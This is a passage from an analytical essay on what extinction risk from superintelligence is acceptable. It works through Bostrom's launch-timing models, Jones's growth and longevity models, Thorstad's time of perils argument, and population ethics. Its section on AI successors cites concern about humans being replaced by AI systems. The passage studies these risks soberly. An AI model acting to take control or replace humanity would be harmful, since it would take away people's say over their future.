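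Estimates about lives of ordinary length are a weak guide to how much anyone would value a life of 1,400 years. The acceptable risk depends entirely on how much better the longer life is. Someone who thinks it is only twice as good as a 40-year life should accept a risk of up to 50%, and someone who thinks it is 10% better should accept up to 9%.

Bostrom considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years, so that more years add little. He thinks the view appeals mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which the new medicine might prevent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Most of these patients clearly wanted to go on living. But they were thinking about their next year, and a person can want one more year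 very much without wanting a thousand more years nearly a thousand times as much.

### When the gamble can wait

The 97% figure applies only to a choice between now and never. Like Binder, Bostrom also asks when to launch if safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate $\lambda$. With no change in the quality of life, people should launch when the risk reaches

$$r^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+\rho+\lambda}.$$

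This is close to Binder's rule, with an ordinary person's chance of dying in place of civilization's. If the risk falls by 10% a year and people do not discount, the threshold is 19%. So the person who would accept a 97% risk if it were her only chance should refuse a 20% risk if she can wait a few months.

The table applies his formula to a system that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if people launched it today.

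| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait without discounting | Risk at launch | Best wait at a 3% discount rate | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 15 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 11 years | 15% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 4 years | 3% |

Without discounting, people should wait longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it hardly improves, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Discounting makes people wait longer because it shrinks the value of the distant years that a successful launch would add. But if the launch would make life much better, discounting shortens the wait, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

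Even an infinitely good prize would not justify launching at every level of risk, because a better prize also gives people more reason to make sure they get it. If the risk falls by 10% a year and people discount the future at 3% a year, they should still wait whenever the risk is above 34%.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest soon after a system exists, when researchers can study it and use it to help them. He therefore suggests moving quickly until the system is ready and then pausing, usually for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret programs or less careful countries, or become permanent.

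People can also use tests to decide when to stop waiting. In one of his models, they start with no idea which of seven levels, from 1% to 99%, the risk is, so their average estimate is 50%. Each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, their average estimate is 40%. It falls to about 24% if the system passes and rises to about 64% if it fails. People who act on these results launch early if the system is safe and wait longer if it is dangerous.

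Next year the recommended wait will be a year shorter, even if the average person still has 40 years left then, because the risk will be lower. One reader had worried that the same delay would be recommended again each year, so people following this advice would never launch. Bostrom thinks endless delay is possible for other reasons, such as that the people in charge might always be too young and healthy to be in a hurry.

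His models also support the hope that long-lived people would protect the future. Suppose other medical advances have already given everyone 1,400 years to live, and superintelligence would only make life twice as good. If people had to launch it now or never, they should accept a risk of up to 50%, because the improvement would apply to all their remaining years and so the number of years cancels out. But if the risk falls by 10% a year, they should wait until it is about 0.34%. People with 40 years left should launch at about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the long-lived people would wait 47 years and the others only nine.

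Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about a society that expects aging to slow by 90% within five years. Such a society might do best to launch in about 50 years, since most people alive now would live to benefit. Discounting again weakens the effect. At a 3% discount rate, people who already have 1,400 years left to live should launch at an 11% risk, and people with 40 years left should launch at a 25% risk.

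### Objections to the 97% figure

A reader of Bostrom's paper compared two choices. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy is the same in both, and Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Yet most people would think it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. The reader argued that the first choice is even worse if later generations matter at all, because in the second the surviving 3% could have children.

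Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, because it leaves out diminishing returns, the distribution of benefits and much else. He added that actively killing people might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same, and that the certain deaths would leave people's lives far more unequal.

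This is a fair reply about the model, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Harsanyi's theorem has the same consequence if people care only about their own survival. Someone who finds that consequence unacceptable should doubt that adding up individual life expectancies captures what is bad about extinction.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work on existential risk, objects more broadly that Bostrom's paper ignores most of what people want. He cares about future generations, so he thinks an analysis that leaves them out is not really about his interests. He guesses that if ordinary people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question was crazy rather than name 95%, 20% or even 1%.

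He has no survey to support this guess, and people may refuse such questions partly because they find them bizarre. But his main point stands. A person who values 40 good years at 40 and the survival of her children and her society at another 400 would lose 440 if everyone died. If a successful launch would raise the value of her own years to 1,400, she would accept a risk of up to 1,360/1,800, or 76%. If she still values the survival of others at 400 but discounts her own years at 3%, they are worth 18 without the launch and 33 with it, and the risk she would accept falls to about 3%. Bostrom told other critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting stance as a complete view, but thinks it is worth studying as one part of a more complicated one.

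Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery is weak here because a heart patient risks only her own life and can refuse the operation. Launching a superintelligent system would be more like a few surgeons deciding to operate on eight billion people, some of them healthy.

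Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Haggstrom regards this as a way of avoiding responsibility for a paper whose calculations mostly favor an early launch. Haggstrom seems too harsh on Bostrom, who states the restrictions on his analysis openly, but he is right that policymakers might remember the comparison to surgery but forget these restrictions.

Other readers pointed out that extinction may not be the worst outcome, because if a few people controlled the system, they could use it to dominate everyone else forever. If the bad outcome were as bad for a person as 1,400 good years would be good, her acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%. A few readers also argued that there may be safer ways to live longer, such as ordinary medical research. If one of them is likely to succeed in time, most of the case for accepting a high risk disappears.

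The evidence that superintelligence would stop aging is uncertain. In one version of the paper, Bostrom says it is clear that people alive today would live longer on average if developers built superintelligence reasonably soon. In the version he posted for discussion, he makes the safer claim that this is plausible.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk a society should accept for faster economic growth, and then for longer lives. He works through two models in the earlier working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023).

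In the simpler model, a society runs an advanced AI system for $T$ years. Each year of use raises consumption by $g$, which Jones sets at 10%, and carries a risk $\delta$ of ending the world. To keep the calculation simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. If there are $N$ people, each with a yearly utility of $u(c)$ from consuming $c$, and the discount rate is $\rho$, expected utility is

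$$e^{-\delta T}\,\frac{N}{\rho}\,u\!\left(c_0 e^{gT}\right).$$

Population and discounting multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of $T$. Running the system slightly longer risks the loss of $u(c)$ at the rate $\delta$ and gains consumption worth $g\,c\,u'(c)$. The society should stop when these are equal:

$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so the ratio starts at about 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, the society should run the system until the ratio reaches 10.

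How long that takes depends on a number called curvature, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. A curvature of 1 means that utility grows with the logarithm of consumption. If the curvature is above 1, utility has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed.

| Curvature | Years of use at 1% a year | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted at 1% a year | Total risk accepted at 2% a year |
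|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0% |

With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly that people should not stop until consumption has grown 55-fold. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after consumption has risen 57%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the right side of the equation is 5, which is already below 6, so they should never start.

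In the logarithmic case, making each year of use safer would increase the chance that the system eventually killed everyone. If the yearly risk were 0.5% instead of 1%, the society would run the system for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%.

In this model, poorer people should accept larger risks because they gain more from extra consumption. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of her own consumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, she would want to use the system for about five years, at a total risk of 10%, while the average American would want to shut it down at once.

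### When success also means a longer life

In Jones's richer model, a society can use an AI system that permanently speeds up growth but carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without the system, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year in one case and immediately becomes infinite in the other, which Jones calls a singularity. He also considers a system that halves mortality, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest risk that the society should accept in each case.

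| Curvature | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Singularity, same mortality | Singularity, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies accepting only a small risk. When the curvature is 2, an average American today has a utility of 6 out of a maximum of 7, so no amount of money could make life more than a sixth better. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity". That is roughly true for curvatures of 2 and 3, but not for nearly logarithmic utility, where the acceptable risk rises from 35% with 10% growth to 93% with a singularity.

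Longer lives make much larger risks acceptable. In this model, extra years don't lose their value as extra goods do, and Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern the chance of being alive. Houlden (2024), extending *The AI Dilemma*, explains why the acceptable risks come out near 25%. Jones adds a 1% discount rate to a 1% yearly chance of dying. Halving mortality reduces the sum from 2% to 1.5%, which alone justifies a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, however little people value the extra wealth.

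More concern for later generations lowers the risk a society will accept when mortality stays the same, but raises it when the AI system also halves mortality. Jones represents greater concern by lowering the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%. With mortality unchanged, the acceptable risk for a singularity then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a curvature of 2. With mortality halved, it rises from 30% to 91%.

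This happens because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He therefore gives another example, in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their life expectancy doubles the number of people alive at any time, and someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting should accept a risk of up to 50%.

Both results depend on the world having room for more people. If it could support only a fixed population, longer lives would leave room for fewer births, and the total number of years lived each century would stay the same. An impartial agent who only added up good years would then accept no risk for a longer life expectancy, though a selfish person already alive would still accept a large risk.

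Houlden adds ordinary growth to the simpler model. If consumption rises by 2% a year even without AI, a society with nearly logarithmic utility should use a system with a yearly risk of 1% for 15 years instead of 37. It has less reason to take the risk because it will eventually get richer anyway. He also considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause can raise the total value of the future by as much as 3.3%, but in many of his cases it lowers the value slightly because it delays faster growth. In 2025 he corrected an error in his calculation of the best pause length and found some cases in which pausing was worthwhile.

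Jones says that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. He leaves out spending on safety, and he acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. His figures still show that the risk people will accept depends heavily on what the gamble offers, since people who are already rich have little reason to risk their lives for more wealth but much more reason to do so for a cure for aging.

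### Do people who expect longer lives take more care?

Economists have studied the effect of life expectancy on much smaller decisions. In *HIV and Sexual Behavior Change* (2012), Emily Oster examined why many people in sub-Saharan Africa had changed their sexual behavior so little in response to HIV. She found that risky sex fell more in places where people could expect to live longer if they avoided HIV. The formula for the one-off gain predicts this, since people with more years ahead risk losing more for the same pleasure.

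People who expect shorter lives also invest less in themselves. Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that usually kills in middle age. Those who learned they carried the mutation completed less education and job training than those who learned they did not. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell by 70% between 1946 and 1953, which raised the life expectancy of 15-year-old girls by about 4%. Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney (2009) compared girls with boys across districts and found that this change increased girls' years of schooling by about 4%.

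This is fairly strong evidence that people plan further ahead when they expect to live longer, because the Sri Lankan boys provide a comparison group and the people at risk of Huntington's disease had the same odds before they found out. But schooling benefits the person who gets it, whereas a person who helps to prevent extinction bears the whole burden of her effort and shares the benefit with everyone. A selfish person may therefore leave the work to others even if she expects to live for centuries.

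Environmental protection is a closer comparison because it has the same problem. Fabio Mariani, Agustín Pérez-Barahona and Natacha Raffin (2010) modeled a society in which people who expect to live longer spend more on the environment, and a cleaner environment lengthens their lives. The society can also get stuck with short lives and heavy pollution, since people who expect to die young see little reason to clean up. Countries with higher life expectancy tend to have better environmental records, but they also tend to be richer and better governed, so this does not show that longevity is the cause.

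Surveys that compare age groups have a similar weakness. Mark Andor, Christoph Schmidt and Stephan Sommer (2018) found that older heads of households in Germany were less worried about climate change and less willing to support subsidies for renewable energy. Older people have fewer years left to suffer from a warmer climate, but they also grew up at a different time. Many have grandchildren who will live through the warming, which should make them more concerned if they weigh their families' futures as well as their own.

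## Counting people who are not yet born

Grandchildren who are already alive count on almost any view that counts other people. Extinction would also prevent later generations from being born, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss. The answer can change the acceptable risk by a factor of millions.

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole possible history of civilization lasted a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

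On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. This excludes people in the distant future, because they will exist only if nobody ends humanity first. Suppose that each of the 8 billion people alive today has 40 good years left. A war that kills 99% of them would take away about 317 billion years of life, and killing the last 80 million people would take away another 3.2 billion, about 1% as much.

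The total view also counts the welfare of people who would otherwise never exist. Suppose that 10<sup>16</sup> people (ten million billion) could still live for 70 good years each. A population of about 700 million, less than a tenth of today's, would reach that total in a billion years. Killing the last 80 million people would then take away 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> good years of life, about 2 million times as many as killing the first 99%.

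That comparison assumes the population would recover. If it stayed 99% smaller forever, the war would also prevent 99% of the later lives, and the majority's answer would be right even on the total view. This is plausible because a war that destroyed people, farms and factories in the same proportion might leave the survivors about as well off as before, with no new reason to have large families.

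Parfit noted that two different groups would agree with him. Utilitarians such as Sidgwick would mourn the lost happiness. Other people see little value in a sum of happiness but care about science, the arts and progress toward a just world, and would expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries. For this second group, the acceptable risk need not keep falling as the possible population grows, because ten times as many people would not necessarily achieve ten times as much.

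### The standard case with 10<sup>16</sup> more people

If everyone alive today receives the one-off gain of 0.4 of a year, the gain is worth 3.2 billion years in all. Next to 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> years, the time that living people have left is too small to matter, so on the total view the acceptable risk is

$$r^* \approx \frac{3.2\times10^{9}}{7\times10^{17}} \approx 4.6\times10^{-9},$$

or about 5 in a billion. Counting only the living, it was 0.99%.

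The acceptable risk for a 1% lasting gain is still 0.99%, because the number of people cancels out as before. So Goetz's reply to the altruist works no matter how many unborn people the altruist adds, as long as they all share the gain.

| What the gamble offers | Acceptable risk, counting only the living | Acceptable risk, counting 10<sup>16</sup> future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 of a year for everyone alive today | 0.99% | 5 in a billion |
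| A 1% gain that lasts 1,000 years | 0.99% | 1 in 9 million |
| A 1% gain that lasts forever | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| A lasting 1% gain now instead of safely in ten years | 0.25% | 1 in 900 million |

The last two rows show how easily the 0.99% can change. If people could have the improvement safely ten years later, only those living during those ten years would lose anything by refusing the gamble, because the unborn will live after the improvement arrives.

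### Delay and risk on the largest scale

Bostrom (2003) made this comparison in *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper on what humanity loses by being slow to settle other stars. He estimated that our galactic supercluster has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives. His figure was larger for simulated people running on computers powered by those stars.

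Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about advancing technology as fast as possible, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future would last one billion years, waiting a year loses a billionth of it, whereas extinction loses everything. A delay of ten million years would therefore be only as bad as a 1% risk of extinction. By the same arithmetic, someone who could bring that whole future forward by ten years should accept an extinction risk of at most one in 100 million.

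Bostrom thought that a person-affecting utilitarian would find the choice harder. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, which he considered comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. Preventing it would therefore be very important, but not overriding. If some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, speed matters too, because they could die before it happens. His later calculations about superintelligence develop this idea.

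His comparison leaves out the other risks humanity might face during the wait. If there is a 0.1% annual risk of extinction that the new technology would remove, a ten-year delay adds about a 1% risk of extinction. The expected loss from that risk is a million times the loss from the lost time itself. In that case, even someone who cares only about the very long run might want to hurry.

### If the danger never ends

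The figure of 5 in a billion also assumes a long future. Many of the people most worried about extinction think it quite likely this century. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, pointed out that if the risk stays this high, humanity probably has little future to lose.

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth $v$, and the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. The expected value of the future is then

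$$0.8v + 0.8^2v + 0.8^3v + \dots = 4v.$$

Now suppose that someone adds $\varepsilon$ to this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century falls to $0.8-\varepsilon$. If humanity does survive, it has had one century worth $v$ and can expect four more, so the future becomes worth

$$(0.8-\varepsilon)\times 5v = 4v - 5v\varepsilon.$$

The expected loss is the added risk multiplied by five centuries of value. With a constant population, five centuries contain 500 years of life for each person alive at any one time, so the acceptable risk for the one-off gain is 0.4/500, or 0.08%. This is about a twelfth of the selfish person's figure, but more than 100,000 times the figure with 10<sup>16</sup> future people.

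Thorstad's other models give different results. They include cases where later centuries are worth more than this one or where the danger passes. The table shows their results for the one-off gain.

| Assumption about the future | Centuries of value at stake | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk every century | 5 | 0.08% |
| The same, but the tenth century is worth ten times the first, and so on | 25 | 0.016% |
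| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 19 | 0.02% |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 801 | 0.0005% |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 8,001 | 0.00005% |

A huge future therefore requires that the danger be high only briefly and then become very low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for this weekend only and the other for a year. The first can expect a long life if she survives, so it makes sense for her to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does today, so she might as well enjoy herself.

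Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety unconvincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how greater wisdom would cut the risk by the enormous factor required. Space settlements would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only about one in 10,000 per century. A hostile machine or an engineered disease could probably reach Mars too.

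The most developed argument is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies care less about extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the worst dangers come from new technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also steer one toward it. He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by bringing civilization under unified control.

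These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall, but they do not establish his conclusion. Suppose an agent thinks it 90% likely that the 20% risk will last forever and 10% likely that it will fall to 0.1% after two centuries. The future is then worth about 85 centuries on average, and the acceptable risk is about 0.005%. As with uncertain hazard rates, most of the average comes from the safer possibility. To defend a figure close to 0.08%, Thorstad would have to show that a lasting fall in risk is very unlikely, but he shows only that nobody has given a good argument for one.

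### Is it a loss never to exist?

In 1973 Jan Narveson summed up the person-affecting view by saying that we favor making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. The view is attractive because nobody can complain about not being born. But who is born depends on small accidents of timing, so almost any large policy eventually changes who exists. If a country uses up its soil and water, different couples will meet and have different children, and after a few centuries nobody alive would have existed under a more careful policy. A strict person-affecting view then implies that the damage harms none of them. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

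Most people also think it wrong to create a child who will only suffer. Suppose that the misery of possible people counts but their happiness doesn't, and that one in a million of the 10<sup>16</sup> future people will have a life as bad as a normal life is good. Those lives would contain 700 billion years of suffering, more than twice the 320 billion good years that living people have left, so extinction would be an improvement. Few defenders of this asymmetry accept that conclusion, and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that the asymmetry doesn't support it.

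The total view has its own well-known problem, which Parfit derived from modest assumptions. Suppose that in world A, a billion people each have a welfare of 100. Another billion people at 50 are then added elsewhere, with lives worth living and no effect on the original billion. This hardly seems to make the world worse. Next, everyone moves to 80, so the worse-off half gains more than the better-off half loses. That seems to be an improvement, so two billion people at 80 can't be worse than world A. If adding happy people makes the world better, as the total view implies, repeating these steps eventually leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living, which would be the best of all these worlds. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

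A person who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion can still think that extinction is much worse than a war that leaves survivors. She might believe that it matters greatly whether there are any people in the future, but very little how many there are. Even a tiny concern for each unborn person affects how much risk a person accepts. If someone gives each unborn person's welfare a millionth of the weight she gives a living person's, she accepts a 0.31% risk for the one-off gain.

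### Projects that outlive their owners

Billions of people will die, many of them horribly, whether or not humanity goes extinct. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that the key difference seems to be whether others survive them, and asks why that matters. Some philosophers think people should conserve humanity because it already exists and is valuable, as they might conserve an ancient forest. Samuel Scheffler suggested a more personal reason.

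In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. In another version, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile. Scheffler expected most people to lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher would see little point in research that needs another 50 years. Knowing that they themselves will die doesn't stop people from caring about such work. Scheffler concluded that in some respects it matters more to people that strangers will live after them than that they themselves survive.

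This concern is not impartial, because the researcher needs successors to finish her work but does not care whether 10 billion or 10<sup>16</sup> people come after them. If she values the success of such projects as much as her own remaining 40 years, her acceptable risk for the one-off gain falls from 0.99% to 0.50%, and it stays there however many people might live in the future.

Scheffler's argument matters more when the disaster would come after the gambler's death. A purely selfish person who doesn't need a future for her projects would accept even certain extinction in 60 years for a gain today. But if knowing humanity was doomed would take a quarter of the value out of her life, a failed gamble would lose her ten years' worth of welfare. She would then accept a risk of at most 4% for a gain of 0.4 years' worth.

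The philosophers who replied to Scheffler in the same book doubted that so much depends on posterity. Harry Frankfurt, for example, thought that people could still enjoy music and friendship. Scheffler also had to explain why people are untroubled that the Earth will eventually become uninhabitable. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding, and the audience laughs at him. Perhaps people need humanity to last for several more centuries but not forever. No experiment can test this idea properly, but it describes ordinary concern for the future better than the total view does.

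### What the living would pay for their own protection

People who give the unborn no weight still have a strong interest in preventing extinction, because they would die in it. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the American government's ordinary rules for valuing safety to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Relying mainly on Ord's estimates, they find at least a 17% chance that one of these will kill at least five billion people within a century. This implies that an American has about a 1% risk of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

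They proposed a set of programs that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expected it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, saving them is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions they thought more reasonable, the benefits were more than 20 times the cost.

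The 0.1-point figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it only by saying that the programs would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds consistent with the evidence. The figure still leaves some room for error, since the programs would break even at about 0.08 points, counting only Americans alive today.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from nearly the standard case, expressed in dollars. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year's output per person. If $10 million is the value of 40 years of life, $100,000 is worth 0.4 of a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%.

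How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. If $s$ is the share of output that people devote to safety, the best choice in his model satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of life}.$$

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right side is 0.018, so people should spend nearly 2% of output every year.

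His main estimate is much higher, at 15.8% of output a year for ten years. He assumes that safety work could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. When he let the assumptions vary randomly over wide ranges, the average was above 8%. In most cases it was worth spending at least 1%, which Stanford GSB (2026) translates into more than $310 billion a year for the United States. In some cases, where the risk was low and spending was ineffective, the best amount was zero. He gives no value to future generations in any of these estimates.

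Economists estimate the dollar value of a life from real choices, such as the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, but nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes. Jones's results are therefore good evidence that self-interest can justify spending very large sums if the money reduces the risk, but much weaker evidence that 8% or 16% is the right amount.

Giving people who are not yet born the same weight as the living would justify almost any expense to reduce the risk of extinction. If 10<sup>16</sup> people are still to come, lowering that risk by one in a billion would be worth every living person giving up about a month of good life. Shulman and Thornley say an argument with this implication "overshoots", because no democratic government could follow it for long. They think a policy based on the interests of the living would reduce existential risk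 by almost as much. That policy would give less support to measures such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization, and they suggest that governments should fund those to the extent that voters are willing to pay.

### When successors count too

Counting people who are not yet born usually makes an impartial agent more cautious, but not if other beings would have good lives in humanity's place. On the total view, welfare counts wherever it occurs. Mogensen mentions that if human minds were emulated on computers, it would be unclear whether humanity had gone extinct. AI systems with feelings might be much less like people than such emulations and still have good lives.

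Suppose that if humans die out, such successors take over and have a future worth a fraction $k$ of the human one, and that they would not exist otherwise. Extinction then costs only the rest, and the acceptable risk for a lasting gain $g$ becomes

$$r^* = \frac{g}{1+g-k}.$$

For a 1% gain, the highest risk of extinction the agent would accept is the usual 0.99% if $k$ is zero, 2.0% if $k$ is one half and 9.1% if $k$ is 0.9. If the successors' future would be as good as humanity's ($k = 1$), she would accept certain extinction for that gain, and if it would be better, she would accept extinction without any gain. A person who counts only living humans would still accept a risk of at most 0.99%.

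*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that this reasoning is dangerous because people who find it persuasive are helping to build AI. If AI systems could be much happier than humans while using fewer resources, a consistent utilitarian would want the resources to go to the AI systems. The essay acknowledges that the people it criticizes might never endorse human extinction, but it raises the concern that they would accept some risk of it, for example by releasing AI systems they believed had good values even though the public had voted to keep humans in control.

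Utilitarians reply that nobody has to choose between humans and digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom considered giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that benefit enormously from them and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would regard this as 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it nearly as good as keeping everything, because advanced technology would make even 0.01% far more than they have now. AI Frontiers objects that people can't control the outcome so precisely, and that the compromise shows whom utilitarians would favor if they had to choose.

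Utilitarianism also gives a reason for caution, because nobody knows whether machines can feel anything. If there is an even chance that equally successful successors would feel nothing, $k$ is one half on average, and the acceptable risk falls from 100% back to 2.0%. This doubt protects humans only while it lasts and only if the successors would not be much happier than people.

The criticism is right that the total view gives humans no special protection, but the essay offers little evidence about AI companies. It relies on personal and professional connections between effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These connections do not show what risks anyone would accept. The essay also cites a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction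 because they think AI will be morally superior.

AI Frontiers recommends a theory called Eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely they are connected to the person choosing. Most people already give family more weight than strangers, and Eigenism is a version of this. Under it, replacing humanity with unfamiliar machines would count as a terrible loss. But people who will live in a million years are also barely connected to anyone alive today, so the theory would remove most of the unborn from the calculation too. The acceptable risk for the one-off gain would then rise from 5 in a billion back toward the figure for living people alone.

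## Taking small risks repeatedly, and the limits of expected utility

All the acceptable risks so far are for a single gamble, but Goetz worried about what happens when people keep gambling. He supposed that once a century, someone in a conflict uses a technique that has a 3 in a million chance of ending life. If $p$ is that chance, the expected number of centuries until a gamble fails is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{1}{p},$$

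which is 333,333 centuries, or 33.3 million years. Goetz's essay has 33.8 million because of a slip in the arithmetic.

He then supposed that the pace of events keeps accelerating. If it doubles every 100 years, the next $T$ calendar years contain as many events as

$$\frac{100}{\ln 2}\left(2^{T/100}-1\right)$$

years at today's pace. Setting this equal to 33.3 million gives about 1,800 calendar years. If the pace doubles every two years, a figure that Goetz took from the futurist Ray Kurzweil and did not recommend, life has about 47 years left. His own rougher estimates were 2,000 and 40.

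The short times depend on people gambling extraordinarily often. By the end of the 1,800 years, people would be risking all life about six times a day, and by the end of the 47 years, about once every five minutes. One reader objected that exponential change never goes on forever, just as rats in a grain store cannot keep multiplying.

### Does life have to end?

If the risks are independent, life is certain to end only if their sum grows without limit, as it does when the risk is constant, however small. But if the risk starts at 3 in a million per century and falls by 1% each century, all the risks from now on add up to only 0.03%, so life has a 99.97% chance of never ending in this way.

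Technology might also stop producing new dangers. A reader suggested that the laws of physics may allow only a finite number of technologies that could end life. If there are a thousand, and each carries a one-time risk of 3 in a million, the total risk is about 0.3%. Nobody knows whether such a limit exists. If there is a 10% chance that it does, life has about a 10% chance of outlasting these dangers, and otherwise one of them will eventually end it. Another participant concluded that Goetz had shown only that rationality might, as far as anyone knows, doom civilization, which seems right.

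Spreading to other stars would help even if some disasters spread too. If one disaster in a thousand reaches every settlement and the survivors always recover from the rest, the expected time before extinction rises from 33 million years to 33 billion. But Goetz thought 3 in a million was too low and expected the risk to grow with population and technology. A lasting risk of 20% a century, as in Thorstad's simplest model, would end humanity in about five centuries on average.

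### How acceptable steps add up

Taking a 1% risk for a 1% lasting gain multiplies expected utility by 0.99 × 1.01, or 0.9999. After 100 such gambles, the chance of survival is only 37%, but expected utility is still 99% of what it was at the start because the survivors are 2.7 times as well off.

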